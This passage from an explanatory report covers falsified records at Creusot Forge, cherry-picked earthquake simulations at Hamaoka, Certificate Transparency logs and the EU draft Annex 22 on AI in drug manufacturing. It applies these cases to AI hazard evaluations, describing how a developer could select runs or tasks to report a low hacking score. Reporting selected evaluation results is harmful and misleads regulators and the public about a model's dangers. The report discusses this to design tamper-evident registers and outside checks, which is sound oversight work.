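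The exclusion exists because a validation test carried out in March is useful in June only if the system still behaves the same way. Drapeau accepts this reasoning but argues that varying output is not the main difficulty, since drug makers already manage variation in biological tests and greater variation in people. The bigger problems are that a manufacturer often cannot inspect a language model's training data, and that the vendor can change the model without notice. The manufacturer then cannot prove that its test questions were new to the model, or that it is still using the model it tested.

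That explains the risk better than the draft's own distinction does. A fixed image model from an outside vendor would fall within the annex because the same input always gives the same output, but its buyer might be just as unable to prove that the model had not already seen the test photographs. The requirement for independent test data would catch this problem, which a check on whether outputs repeat would miss.

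Drapeau suggests approving a particular person to use a particular version of a system for a particular task, and reassessing the approval if the person, version or task changes. He concedes that reviewers may miss errors in fluent text and tend to trust machines too much.

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a serious example of that weakness at a drug company advised by the consultant Sachin Bhandari. The company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems. Staff approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then compared the ratings by site and found that no problem at one site had ever been rated high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool gave a low or medium rating when it did not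 find words such as "sterile", so it underrated some high-risk problems.

No single record in that case looked wrong. The reviewers found the error because the company had kept months of ratings and could sort them by site. This is one company's experience, as told by its adviser, but it is a good argument for keeping AI outputs in bulk with their metadata, even if a person has approved each one.

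Industry has pressed regulators to drop the exclusion. ISPE asked for high-level expectations for more advanced models, with controls that depend on the risk. At a meeting in February 2026, companies asked that generative AI be allowed even in critical uses, according to notes by EMA (2026). The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) lists the questions for experts, including whether some critical decisions are such that no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be enough, and how manufacturers could preserve independent audits when an AI system runs on someone else's cloud.

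### Status in December 2026

None of the new European texts was final at the start of December 2026. The consultation on Annex 11, Annex 22 and a revised chapter about documentation closed on 7 October 2025. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports about 2,900 comments on Annex 11, and Pharmaceutical Online reports about 1,300 on Annex 22.

The timetable has slipped. *EMA's Plans for the next three Years* gave the first quarter of 2026 as the target for the final text of the documentation chapter, which the inspectors were revising in parallel with Annex 11. A later work plan, summarised in GMP Publishing's *EMA*, moved the inspectors' target for finishing the chapter, Annex 11 and Annex 22 to the last quarter of 2026, with publication to follow. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication of Annex 22 in early 2027. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How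 Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described all three texts as works in progress.

Part 11 remains in force in the United States, along with the FDA's narrower enforcement policy. In Europe, the 2011 version of Annex 11 still applies, so a manufacturer can decide, based on its own risk assessment, that a system does not need an audit trail.

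## Falsified quality records for nuclear reactor parts

Nuclear regulators rely on manufacturers' records for much the same reason as drug regulators. The surest way to find out how much force steel can take is to break a sample, and nobody can do that to a reactor vessel about to enter service. The manufacturer tests spare material instead, and customers and regulators judge the part largely from those results. For decades, staff at Creusot Forge, a steelworks in Burgundy that makes some of the largest parts of French reactors, kept internal documents that contradicted the ones they gave customers.

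### From a steel fault to the files

The discovery began with faulty steel. In late 2014 Areva, the state-owned company that had bought the forge in 2006, tested a vessel head similar to the one it had made for Flamanville 3, a reactor under construction in Normandy. One zone contained 0.30% carbon against a target of 0.22%, according to the US nuclear regulator (Federal Register, 2018). Carbon concentrates in parts of a large ingot as it cools, and the forge should cut those parts off. Any excess carbon that remains makes the steel stronger but less tough, so it cracks more easily under sudden stress.

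Bernard Fontana, then chief executive of Areva's reactor business, told a parliamentary hearing in October 2016 that the carbon-rich zone had been missed because earlier rules required tests only in certain other zones of each part (Le Déaut and Sido, 2017, *La sûreté des équipements sous pression nucléaires*). A complete and accurate test file would therefore have missed the fault, and nobody had falsified a record to hide it.

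The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, asked Areva to review the quality of the forge's other work. Areva hired an independent inspection body, Lloyd's Register Apave, and submitted the conclusions in October 2015. ASN called the review "relatively superficial" because it went back only to 2010, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Shortcomings identified in Le Creusot quality checks* (2016). Lloyd's Register Apave had warned that it could not reach an overall conclusion about earlier work, according to the Reuters journalist De Clercq. ASN told Areva to go back at least to 2004, when the forge made its first parts for Flamanville.

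The same auditor then inspected the manufacturing files, and in early 2016 it found several conflicting documents for the same test on the same part. On 26 April Areva told ASN that the records of about 400 parts made since 1965 contained irregularities, and that about 50 of those parts were probably in service in French plants.

The auditor found the irregularities in the second phase because it opened the files and looked further back. It was no more independent than it had been in the first phase.

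### The marked files

For each part, the forge kept a manufacturing file that usually ran to several hundred pages. Staff used it to compile an end-of-manufacture report, which went to the customer as proof that the part met its specification. For many of these parts, the customer was EDF, the state-controlled company that runs France's reactors. EDF's *Revue des dossiers de fabrication Creusot Forge des composants installés* (2017) explains that the file also held internal documents that were not in the report.

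Some of the conflicting documents in the suspect files carried two parallel bars (//), so people called the files "dossiers barrés", or marked files. *Areva et le mirage collectif* (Demay, 2017) reports that the bars were on the header. They presumably helped staff keep track of the version that the customer was not supposed to see. They also let auditors pick out the marked files from more than 9,000 without first comparing every page. Auditors would have had far more trouble catching a forger who left no mark or threw the true version away.

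Fontana told the hearing that staff had left out or changed chemical and mechanical values, lost track of forging operations and failed to declare departures from the forge's own specifications. He attributed many cases to a lack of rigour, but a few were serious, such as writing different values on the documents used to accept a part. Areva had claimed on 29 April 2016 that the anomalies were in the past, according to Power Magazine's *Areva Admits to “Irregularities” in Hundreds of Nuclear Plant Components*. Six months later, Fontana testified that they had ended in 2012.

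Inspectors from six countries visited the forge together in late 2016. In *Trip Report*, two of them, Kendzia and Ortega-Luciano (2017), describe six discrepancies they checked in the marked files of parts sold to US power plants.

| Part | What the forge had done | Why the US inspectors accepted the part |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor vessel head, Arkansas Nuclear One 2 | Used steel with less aluminium and nickel than its own specification required | The steel met the US industry code and passed its mechanical tests |
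| Two pressuriser shells, Millstone 2 | Heat-treated each shell a third time, against its own procedure | Later mechanical tests were acceptable, and the code sets no limit on the number of treatments |
| Three steam generator shells, VC Summer 1 | Forged one shell into its round shape above the specified temperature, and two below it | The forge relieved the stresses with heat treatment, and mechanical tests were acceptable |

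The forge could have defended all six to its customers at the time. Staff may have kept quiet because declaring a departure meant writing a justification and waiting for the customer to agree. Inspectors then had to work out, years later, whether the parts were sound.

### Three counts that measure different things

Three figures from the case are easy to confuse.

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
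|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | About 400 parts | Parts made since 1965, for customers in any country, whose files looked suspect |
| September 2016 | 87 irregularities | Problems in the files of parts in EDF's operating reactors |
| September 2017 | 601 deviations | Departures from any applicable rule, in all the forge's files for twelve reactors |

ASN's *Areva NP's Creusot Forge Plant* gives the figure of 87, and Areva's statement *Point d'étape qualité* (2016) dates it to 23 September. The figure was 80 in June and later rose to 89. ASN listed another 25 irregularities separately: 20 in equipment for Flamanville 3, one in a steam generator that EDF had not yet installed, and four in containers for transporting radioactive material.

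The count of 601 came from a wider review than the count of 87, so the increase does not mean that investigators found seven times as much fraud. ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017) explains that by then the review covered every file, marked or not, and counted departures from the forge's internal rules as well as from contracts and regulations. EDF's breakdown shows that 130 of the 601 deviations were from internal rules only, while 471 were from a contractual or regulatory requirement. These figures do not show how many of the deviations someone had deliberately hidden.

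ASN began with the 23 irregularities that looked most important for safety and concluded that 21 did not compromise the equipment. It was still assessing a steam generator at the Bugey plant, and it had suspended the certificate of another at Fessenheim. EDF concluded that none of the 601 deviations cast doubt on the safe operation of the equipment. According to Power Magazine's *Le Creusot Forge*, Areva's successor, Framatome, had analysed 1,925 records by the end of its review of forged parts in French reactors and had found no part delivered to EDF that was unfit for service.

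These results largely support Ségolène Royal, then the energy minister, who insisted in May 2016 that the parts were acceptable and only the documents were wrong. But she said this before most of the checks were done. The documents were a large part of the evidence that the parts were acceptable, so once they were shown to be false, it was no longer clear that the parts were acceptable.

### Fessenheim 2

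In 2008 Creusot Forge made the lower shell, a thick steel ring, of a steam generator for the Fessenheim nuclear plant. A steam generator uses heat from the reactor to boil water. Creusot Forge had cut too little off the ingot, which risked leaving carbon-rich steel in the finished shell. This departed from the technical file that Areva had submitted to ASN, the nuclear regulator, and nobody told ASN.

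ASN certified the generator in 2012. Before issuing such a certificate, it reviews documents, carries out several inspections and considers the results of a high-pressure water test. This test shows that a vessel holds under the test conditions, but it doesn't measure the toughness of the steel at each point. ASN later stated that it would have refused the certificate if it had known about the forging, because Areva had supplied no evidence to justify the departure.

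In May 2016 Areva analysed its internal record and found that the shell did not comply with the industry's manufacturing code. EDF shut the reactor down on 13 June. World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves Fessenheim 2 steam generator* (2018) describes the shutdown as a scheduled maintenance outage. On 18 July ASN suspended the certificate, so EDF could not restart the reactor.

Framatome then had to show that a part it could not cut open was sound. It cast and forged two replicas with the same grade of steel, ingot weight and dimensions, and ran chemical and mechanical tests on them. ASN reports that an independent organisation monitored the mechanical tests and that Framatome supplied results of checks on the generator itself. ASN examined the file with its technical support body, IRSN, and consulted a committee of outside experts. On 12 March 2018, ASN lifted the suspension because the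 steel's properties matched the assumptions in the original design.

The reactor, which had a capacity of 880 megawatts (Dalton, 2016, *EDF Shuts Down Fessenheim-2 Over Le Creusot Irregularities*), had been shut for 21 months. At full power it would have generated about 13 terawatt-hours in that time, or nearly 3% of the electricity France uses in a year, although planned maintenance would have shut it for some of that time anyway. If the forge had declared the short cut in 2008, Areva might still have needed to make the same replicas and run the same tests, but it could have done so before a reactor depended on the part.

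Framatome needed the internal record to make the replicas, because the record showed how the forge had made the original shell. If staff had destroyed it in 2008, the deviation would probably never have been discovered. Even if someone had suspected the deviation, nobody would have known how to reproduce the shell.

A reasonable objection to this kind of repair is that the company that made the replicas wanted them to pass, and the regulator had to decide while a reactor stood idle. According to Demay, Greenpeace complained that late discoveries present the authorities with a fait accompli because an installed part is so expensive to replace. The independent monitoring and expert review reduced this risk but did not remove it.

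ASN did have one strong advantage. The reactor had to stay shut until Framatome proved that the shell was safe, so ASN did not need to prove that it was dangerous. EDF bore the cost of every month the reactor stayed shut, and neither company could gain by delaying. A similar rule for AI would keep a model off the market until its developer had repeated any safety test whose record proved false. The developer would need details of the original setup to repeat the test, just as Framatome needed the ingot's details.

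### The cost of rereading an archive

After auditors found false documents in the marked files, nobody could assume that the unmarked ones were sound, so in September 2016 Areva and EDF extended the review to the whole archive. The forge had nearly 10,000 manufacturing files, more than 6,000 of them for nuclear parts. Areva set up an office with room for 150 people to read the files.

For each finding, a technical committee that included an EDF metallurgist decided whether there was a deviation and which kind of rule it broke. EDF then checked Areva's analysis and sent its conclusions to ASN. From September 2017, EDF had to send ASN the results for each reactor at least two months before restarting it after refuelling, and ASN could withhold permission. The review was due to last until the end of 2018.

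Pierre-Franck Chevet, then ASN's chairman, told a parliamentary inquiry that the archive ran to more than 2 million pages and that someone had to reread each one (Assemblée nationale, *Audition M. Pierre-Franck Chevet, président de l’autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, 2018). He also wanted checks on the parts themselves afterwards, in case the readers had missed a falsification.

Foreign regulators also had to follow up, and US inspectors returned to Le Creusot in March 2019, more than two years after the joint visit. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Framatome Creusot Forge* (2019) describes how Framatome resolved some deviations itself but passed others to its customers, because it had not designed the equipment and could not judge how those deviations would affect it. The inspectors found no safety concerns.

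### Comparing copies in different hands

In January 2016, shortly before the Creusot files came to light, a French metallurgical laboratory discovered that someone had altered reports it had written for a company in the Loire. The company made parts for other manufacturers, some of which supplied the nuclear industry. ASN's *Falsification of materials analysis reports* (2016) explains that the conclusions the end customer received differed from the laboratory's own. Some altered reports concealed that the material had failed to meet its specification. The affected equipment might have included parts for a research reactor under construction, but ASN knew of no affected equipment in service.

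South Korea's nuclear industry had a larger scandal over forged documents. In November 2012 the state-run operator, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, disclosed that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of parts, and two reactors shut down while it replaced the parts. In May 2013, after an anonymous tip, the regulator found forged test reports for safety-related control cables and ordered two running reactors to stop.

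The French laboratory could expose the forgery because it still had the originals and had nothing to gain by hiding the difference. At Creusot Forge, one company controlled both the internal file and the report it sent out. EDF and ASN had copies of some documents, but comparing them with each other would not have exposed the falsification, because they all came from the version the forge sent out.

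A buyer can use separate copies to check a supplier cheaply, because confirming a document costs far less than testing the steel again. Suppose a supplier has altered 5% of a large batch of laboratory reports. If the buyer picks 60 reports at random and asks the laboratory to confirm them, the chance of finding at least one altered report is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The buyer can check for forged certificates in the same way, by asking the body named on each certificate whether it issued it.

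The method fails if the laboratory helps with the forgery or has discarded its copy, or if the supplier chooses which reports to check. It also can't detect a false measurement that the laboratory itself recorded. Buyers could avoid some of these problems by having the laboratory send every report straight to them.

An AI developer that runs its own hazard tests is in the same position as the forge, because it holds both the transcripts and the summary. If an outside evaluator ran the 40 hacking tasks and kept the 400 transcripts, which the EU's Code of Practice doesn't require, a regulator could compare those transcripts with the developer's published result of "3 of 40".

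### Why inspections missed the fraud

ASN's *Manufacturing quality at Creusot Forge* (2017) lists 49 inspections at Le Creusot since 2005, some of them after the discovery. The regulator had also complained to EDF and Areva about the forge. Demay quotes a May 2006 letter in which ASN wrote that numerous incidents had marred the forge's work the year before, including many scrapped parts. So ASN knew that the forge was struggling to make good parts, but did not know that it was giving customers false records of them.

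Poor quality and false records require different inspections. An inspector looking for poor work checks whether a document shows that a part met the rules, and a competently forged document will show that. Chevet told the inquiry that only an expert could suspect a falsification from a single document, and the inspectors had little reason to ask for a second one.

Physical evidence did not reveal the false records either. The Fessenheim generator had passed its pressure test, and most of the other parts turned out to be sound. A sound part with a false record does not break, so an inspector can go on trusting the records for years.

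Supervision also had several layers, each relying on the one below. Areva checked the forge, EDF checked Areva, and ASN oversaw both. Thierry Charles, deputy head of IRSN, told Demay that the first level of control has to be robust, and that doubts about it call the whole system into question. Adding more checkers offers little protection if they all read the same documents sent out by the forge.

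The forge's own audits might have helped managers find the problem. They produced more than 40 negative findings on quality every year from 2011 to 2014, but the forge did not investigate the root causes thoroughly. According to the auditor's report, as quoted by De Clercq, "wider and common issues requiring management attention may not be recognized".

Some employees must have known, because someone drew the bars on the files. Areva interviewed current and former staff to confirm what had happened, but only after the auditors had found the files. With a safe way to report the practice to ASN, employees might have exposed it decades earlier, though in a small industrial town they would still have risked their colleagues' jobs as well as their own.

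### ASN's response in 2018

ASN acknowledged in 2018 that neither the chain of inspection nor the industry's high quality standards had ruled out fraud. It announced several measures for manufacturers, operators and its own staff, four of which directly concern records.

ASN wanted manufacturers and operators to secure their data better. An audit trail like those drug makers use would make it harder to change a test result unnoticed, but it would not stop someone from typing a different value into a separate document for the customer. A forge could prevent that by having its software generate the customer's report directly from the original test data.

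**External cross-checks.** Outside inspection bodies would help supervise manufacturing, take samples and run cross-checks. This is probably the most useful of the four measures, because the manufacturer doesn't control evidence that an outsider measures independently. Its value depends on what the outsider may examine, as the first Creusot audit showed. ASN let manufacturers and operators propose which checks to hand over, so a company could leave out its weakest area unless ASN objected.

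**Mandatory fraud reports** would require operators to tell ASN about any fraud they found. Operators could no longer settle a case quietly with a supplier, and ASN could warn the supplier's other customers. However, the duty begins only when an operator detects a fraud, so a company that fears what it might find has a reason not to look. The duty therefore needs to be combined with checks that the company can't avoid.

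ASN planned to open a **whistleblower channel** in the second half of 2018. Unlike the other measures, it can reach people who already know about a fraud, so it doesn't depend on an inspector choosing the right page. It would have suited Creusot Forge well, where the practice lasted for decades and left visible marks. Former employees have also exposed falsified records in other fields, including at the audit firm that reset its computers' clocks.

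ASN also planned to hire two anti-fraud specialists that year and train its inspectors to look for falsification. It had already searched for fraud in about ten recent inspections. Chevet thought that ASN, which had about 500 staff, needed roughly ten more people, mainly for this work.

None of these measures addresses files that no longer exist. Demay asked whether any of the forge's records had been lost or destroyed over the decades, and neither ASN nor Areva knew. Reviewers could compare only the documents that remained in each file, not any that someone had thrown away. A numbered list of every test, kept outside the forge, would have shown which results were missing.

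ASN allowed the forge to resume nuclear production in January 2018, under closer supervision by Areva, EDF and the regulator. The forge had changed some of its managers and expanded its training, but its document control was still weak in summer 2017. ASN's *Contrôle de la fabrication des équipements sous pression nucléaires (ESPN)* (2017) describes how inspectors found different time limits in the official procedure for taking a steel sample to measure hydrogen and the version that workers used. The discrepancy did not necessarily involve dishonesty, but a worker who followed one instruction would have broken the other, and a later reader of the file would have seen only the official one.

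Checks for falsification have since become part of ordinary supervision. During a routine inspection of Framatome's Saint-Marcel sites on 15 June 2026, ASNR, the authority that replaced ASN, examined how the company prevents, detects and deals with irregularities.

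## Selected earthquake data at the Hamaoka nuclear plant

The operator of the Hamaoka nuclear plant in Japan gave the regulator real computer simulation results, but staff had picked them from a much larger set because they were favourable. At Creusot Forge, by contrast, staff gave customers documents that contradicted the forge's own files.

Hamaoka stands on the Pacific coast, near the expected source of a huge earthquake in the Nankai Trough. Its owner, Chubu Electric, shut it down at the government's request in May 2011, after the Fukushima disaster. The company applied in February 2014 to restart unit 4 and in June 2015 to restart unit 3. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) then had to decide whether the reactors met Japan's stricter new rules.

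### What the regulator reviewed

Much of the review concerned the design basis ground motion, the strongest shaking the plant must withstand. Engineers state its peak acceleration in gal, and 1,200 gal is about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. A lower figure can make earthquake-proofing cheaper and quicker.

Nobody has measured the worst plausible earthquake at Hamaoka, so the company simulated it. Its software modeled the shaking of a large earthquake by combining the shaking of many small ones. It chose some details at random, such as the exact point from which each patch of the fault sent out its waves, so every run produced a different wave.

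Chubu Electric told the NRA that it generated 20 waves for each scenario and chose the one closest to their average as the "representative wave". It judged closeness by the response spectrum, which measures how strongly shaking affects structures that vibrate at different rates. If staff had followed this rule, they would have ended up with a typical wave and could not have chosen which one. The company presented 225 representative waves for scenarios that varied the fault, its angle and the point where the rupture began.

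On 29 September 2023 the NRA judged the resulting ground motions "broadly appropriate", according to minutes published by Shizuoka Prefecture (2024). Chubu Electric's *浜岡原子力発電所の基準地震動について* (2024) explains that the headline figure of 1,200 gal came from a separate method based on past earthquake records. The highest of the 23 fault-simulation waves adopted for units 1 to 4 was 1,173 gal.

### How staff chose the waves

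Chubu Electric's *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026), submitted on 31 March, describes what the company actually did. From 2012 at the latest, it had many sets of 20 waves generated for a scenario, perhaps 100 sets. Each set had its own representative wave, and staff picked the set they wanted. The chosen set followed the stated rule, but the NRA did not know that the others existed.

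In May 2018 the NRA told the company to include a fault close to the plant and to assume that earthquakes could begin nearer the surface. The company moved the assumed upper limit from 8 km deep to 5 km, a more severe assumption. Staff found that none of their sets now had a suitable representative wave, so they built one:

1. They put every wave from every set into a spreadsheet, about 2,000 in the company's example, and extracted those that stayed within the design spectrum derived from the other method.
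2. They plotted these waves and chose a suitable one.
3. They selected 19 more waves so that the chosen one would be closest to the average of the 20.

For scenarios in which two faults rupture together, staff also checked the chosen wave with the engineers responsible for making the plant earthquake-resistant. The choice of wave affected how severely those engineers' own designs would be tested.

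The NRA's staff found that the pools held more than 1,000 waves and in some cases nearly 30,000, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). Kamisawa (2026) guesses in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* that the aim was to avoid going far above 1,200 gal. The company said in March that it had not established what a proper calculation would have given, so the size of the understatement was unknown.

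The company could classify only some of the 225 cases from its contractor's reports:

| How the company obtained the representative wave | Cases |
|---|---|
| Chose one set from many | At least 105 |
| Chose a wave, then 19 others to fit | At least 3 (80 according to staff interviews) |
| Reused the random numbers of a related scenario | 40 |
| Could not tell from the reports | 77 |

A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026) adds that the committee could not judge the other 17 because material was missing.

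### An illustration with 1,000 results

The following numbers are invented. Suppose each simulation gives a single figure for the strength of the shaking, and the figures follow a normal distribution. (Real waves are harder to compare, because they have a whole spectrum in each of three directions.) A company runs the simulation 1,000 times. The share of results between 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations below the mean is

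0.309 − 0.067 = 0.242,

or about 240 results. Staff pick one that lies a full standard deviation below the mean, then choose 19 more from the 240, spread evenly around it. The 20 results agree well with each other, and the chosen one is closest to their average. But that average understates the true one by about one standard deviation.

Chance alone would almost never produce an average that low. The average of 20 random results has a standard deviation of 1/√20, or about 0.22, so it would fall that low about once in 250,000 attempts. Picking the best of many random sets has a smaller effect than deliberately building one, which may be why staff at Hamaoka went further when the assumptions became more severe.

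| How the company obtains its 20 results | How far their average typically lies below the true one |
|---|---|
| Runs 20 simulations and reports them all | 0, give or take 0.22 standard deviations |
| Divides 1,000 results into 50 random sets and reports the lowest | About 0.5 standard deviations |
| Chooses a low result, then 19 others around it | About 1 standard deviation |

A reviewer who sees only the 20 results cannot tell which of these happened. Recalculating the average would only reproduce the company's answer. An expert who knew how much such simulations normally vary might find the 20 suspiciously alike, since results from that narrow band vary only about a quarter as much as they should. But staff could avoid that suspicion by choosing 20 low results with a normal spread. The lowest would have to be about 2.9 standard deviations below the true mean, and a pool of 1,000 would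 contain about two results that low.

### Warnings inside the company

Chubu Electric had a check that might have stopped the practice. In June 2018, after evidence had repeatedly been missing from its review documents, it appointed experienced in-house specialists from outside the ground-motion team to examine the documents. But no rule required the person who approved a document to confirm that the team had dealt with the specialists' comments.

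That August, someone in the department objected that the documents did not explain how the team selected representative waves. Colleagues later questioned the practice of building sets and urged the company several times to describe its actual method. Chubu Electric acknowledges that it never corrected the documents. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that whistleblowers also raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, which senior management dismissed. Wakasugi's *浜岡原子力発電所の不適切事案の調査報告書を読んで* (2026) notes that the committee's list of causes includes institutional factors that made misconduct unlikely to be discovered.

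### The request for originals

The NRA learned of the problem from an outside tip in February 2025, about 17 months after it approved the figures. It began questioning Chubu Electric in May. After the first meeting, the company's staff told its president that they could explain everything on technical grounds, and they held two more meetings with the regulator.

The NRA had asked questions for five months and received only explanations. At the fourth meeting, on 30 October, it asked for the contractor's reports and the contracts, and wanted to check the originals. This request led the department to admit to the company's compliance staff in late November that the reports showed the choice among sets and that it had no reasonable explanation. The company told the NRA on 18 December and the public on 5 January 2026.

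The originals were still badly incomplete. The contractor's reports left out the waves staff had not selected. Staff had instructed the contractor in meetings and emails instead of a detailed written specification, and the few people who reviewed each choice did not write down the reasons for it. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that NRA inspectors found the company had kept almost no records of how it set the ground motion.

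Some of the data was also produced after the questioning began. In July 2026 the NRA's staff reported that Chubu Electric had retroactively collected and rewritten data for 69 of the 225 cases since May 2025. "We suspect there was a cover-up," said the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka.

The company published the committee's report on 14 September 2026 and announced that it would withdraw the restart application and that its president and chairman would resign. The report did not link either man directly to the manipulation. But top management had harshly reprimanded the team over delays, which might have pushed staff into wrongdoing, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The company intends to apply again after reforming itself. In November it announced action against seven former executives. One of them, a former head of the department,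 must return half of two years' salary (Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

### The regulator's response

In January 2026 the NRA ordered the company to report on the fraud, with penalties for refusing or making false statements. The original application carried less legal risk. In May the NRA decided to consider changing the law to criminalize false statements in screening applications, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Criminal Penalties for N-Plant Data Fraud*.

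A criminal penalty would give staff a strong reason not to lie about their method. But it would not require anyone to keep the unselected waves, and prosecutors would struggle to prove a lie without them.

The NRA has been more reluctant to check the data itself. In January it had no plans to extend the investigation to other operators, citing a "trust, but verify" relationship with them and inspections that had found no decline in their safety culture. CNIC's *Data Fabrication Found in Formulating the Basic Earthquake Ground Motion* (2026) replies that the NRA had not noticed a decline at Chubu Electric either. CNIC wants operators to submit and publish primary data, make their calculations traceable and name the people who did them. Publishing primary data would help only if operators had to include the runs they did not use.

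On 24 November an opposition member of parliament, Kotaro Tatsumi, asked the NRA to run its own analyses as a cross-check. The NRA declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026), an article in Shimbun Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. Such a check would be powerful because it would not depend on the company's records. In the illustration, the average of 20 simulations run by the regulator would fall within about 0.44 standard deviations of the true average 95% of the time, so a company average that was a full standard deviation too low would usually look wrong. The regulator would need staff and software to run the simulations, and would still have to judge whether the company's model of the fault was right.

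### A register of every run

A register of all runs would have exposed the selection at Hamaoka without a whistleblower. Before each run, the software would have created a numbered entry with the date, purpose, settings, random numbers and the rule for deciding which results to report. Afterwards it would have added the result or noted a crash. The NRA would have received the 20 waves along with a register listing all 2,000, and could have asked about the other 1,980.

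The timing matters because staff who write the list after seeing the results can leave out inconvenient results. Numbering the entries ensures that a deletion leaves a gap. Since Chubu Electric rewrote data under questioning, outsiders also need a way, such as hashes, to confirm that the company has not replaced the whole register.

A company could still run simulations without recording them in the register. A reviewer could check the register against contractors' invoices and computing bills, but this becomes harder as runs get cheaper. *2009 quake may have prompted data rigging by central Japan nuclear operator* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Kyodo that the manipulation may have begun after a 2009 earthquake, when a new contractor could generate waves more quickly.

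An even simpler defence for simulations would be for the regulator to choose the 20 sets of random numbers after the company has committed to its model of the fault, so that the company has nothing to select.

### Unreported AI evaluation runs

AI developers can make both of the choices that Chubu Electric made. A developer that runs its 40 hacking tasks several times and publishes the lowest score chooses one set of results from many. It could also choose the tasks after seeing the results, which is closer to choosing a wave first and then building a set around it.

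Suppose the model in the earlier example had attempted 200 tasks and solved 40. A random selection of 40 tasks would include about 8 solved ones, and would include 3 or fewer less than 2% of the time. A developer that picks the tasks after seeing the results can always report "3 of 40". It could hand over all 400 transcripts for those tasks, complete and unaltered, and a reviewer would find nothing wrong. The reviewer therefore needs to know about the other 160 tasks as well as have the transcripts of the reported run.

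Selection can be honest, as in 40 cases at Hamaoka where the company reused the random numbers of a related scenario. If two scenarios differ only in how much stress the fault releases, using the same random numbers for both makes the comparison fairer. That is a sound reason, but a wave copied this way also carries over any bias in the original choice. A reviewer would need both the reason for the reuse and the history of the original wave.

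AI developers can also have honest reasons to leave runs out, such as a server crash or a better prompt. If engineers try several prompts in a hazard test, reporting the highest score is cautious, whereas reporting the lowest would be misleading. The register should therefore state why each run was excluded, who made the decision, and whether that person had already seen the score. The developer should also keep the excluded results, as drug makers must.

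The main practical objection is that developers run so many trial and debugging tests that the important entries would be hard to find. Software can number them all with little effort, and a label such as "trial" or "for the safety report" would let reviewers filter them. The developer would have to set the label before the run starts. Otherwise it could call every run a trial until one produced the score it wanted.

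## Certificate Transparency and tamper-evident logs

A company that keeps its own register of runs can rewrite the whole register without detection unless someone outside has something to compare it with. The web had a similar problem with the certificates that identify websites. Certificate Transparency emerged in response and uses public logs that outsiders can check.

### The DigiNotar breach

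When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that the site is what it claims to be. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a browser accepts them from any authority on its list. In the summer of 2011 an intruder took over the servers of one authority, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and issued certificates for other people's websites.

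Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the DigiNotar breach, found 531 false certificates and warned that its list was incomplete (*Black Tulip*, 2012). DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion. On 28 August someone published a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had not revoked. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic to Google from about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

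Investigators could not determine from DigiNotar's logs how many false certificates existed. Most of the logs were on servers the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found evidence of tampering. Suspicious entries were therefore clues at best, and finding none did not rule out false certificates. Investigators also found serial numbers on the servers that matched none of DigiNotar's official records. Because nobody could tell which certificates were false, the industry's standards required revoking every certificate from the affected authorities, including the genuine ones.

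Google had no list it could have searched for certificates issued in its name. The breach motivated the creation of such lists, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). An authority now submits a new certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed receipt that commits the log to including the certificate. Many browsers reject a certificate without receipts from at least two logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

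The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, described the system in RFC 6962. Its successor is RFC 9162, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. They explain that the logs let the people affected detect false certificates, but do not prevent them.

### From a hash to a tree

The logs are built on hashes. A hash of a common type, SHA-256, is 32 bytes long, however large the file. If a developer gives an outsider the hash of a transcript and later edits the transcript, the edited version will no longer match the hash. The developer cannot hide the edit by finding a different file with the same hash, because that would take an impossible amount of computing.

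If each entry is hashed separately, the outsider has to store a hash for every entry. With a hash chain, the outsider only has to store the latest link. The first link is the hash of entry 1, and each later link is the hash of the previous link together with the next entry. The latest link therefore depends on every entry so far, and altering entry 3 would change every link from the third onwards.

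Checking a hash chain is slow because confirming that entry 3 is still there requires recomputing all the later links. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event is in a log of 80 million, while the paper's own design needed 3 kilobytes.

They achieved this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. With eight entries, h3 is the hash of entry 3, h34 is the hash of h3 and h4 together, and so on up to a single root:

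```
                   root
              /            \
         h1234              h5678
        /     \            /     \
     h12       h34      h56       h78
    /   \     /   \    /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose a reviewer has the root and a copy of entry 3, and wants to know whether that entry is in the log. The keeper supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The reviewer then:

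1. hashes entry 3 to get h3;
2. combines h3 with h4 to get h34;
3. combines h12 with h34 to get h1234;
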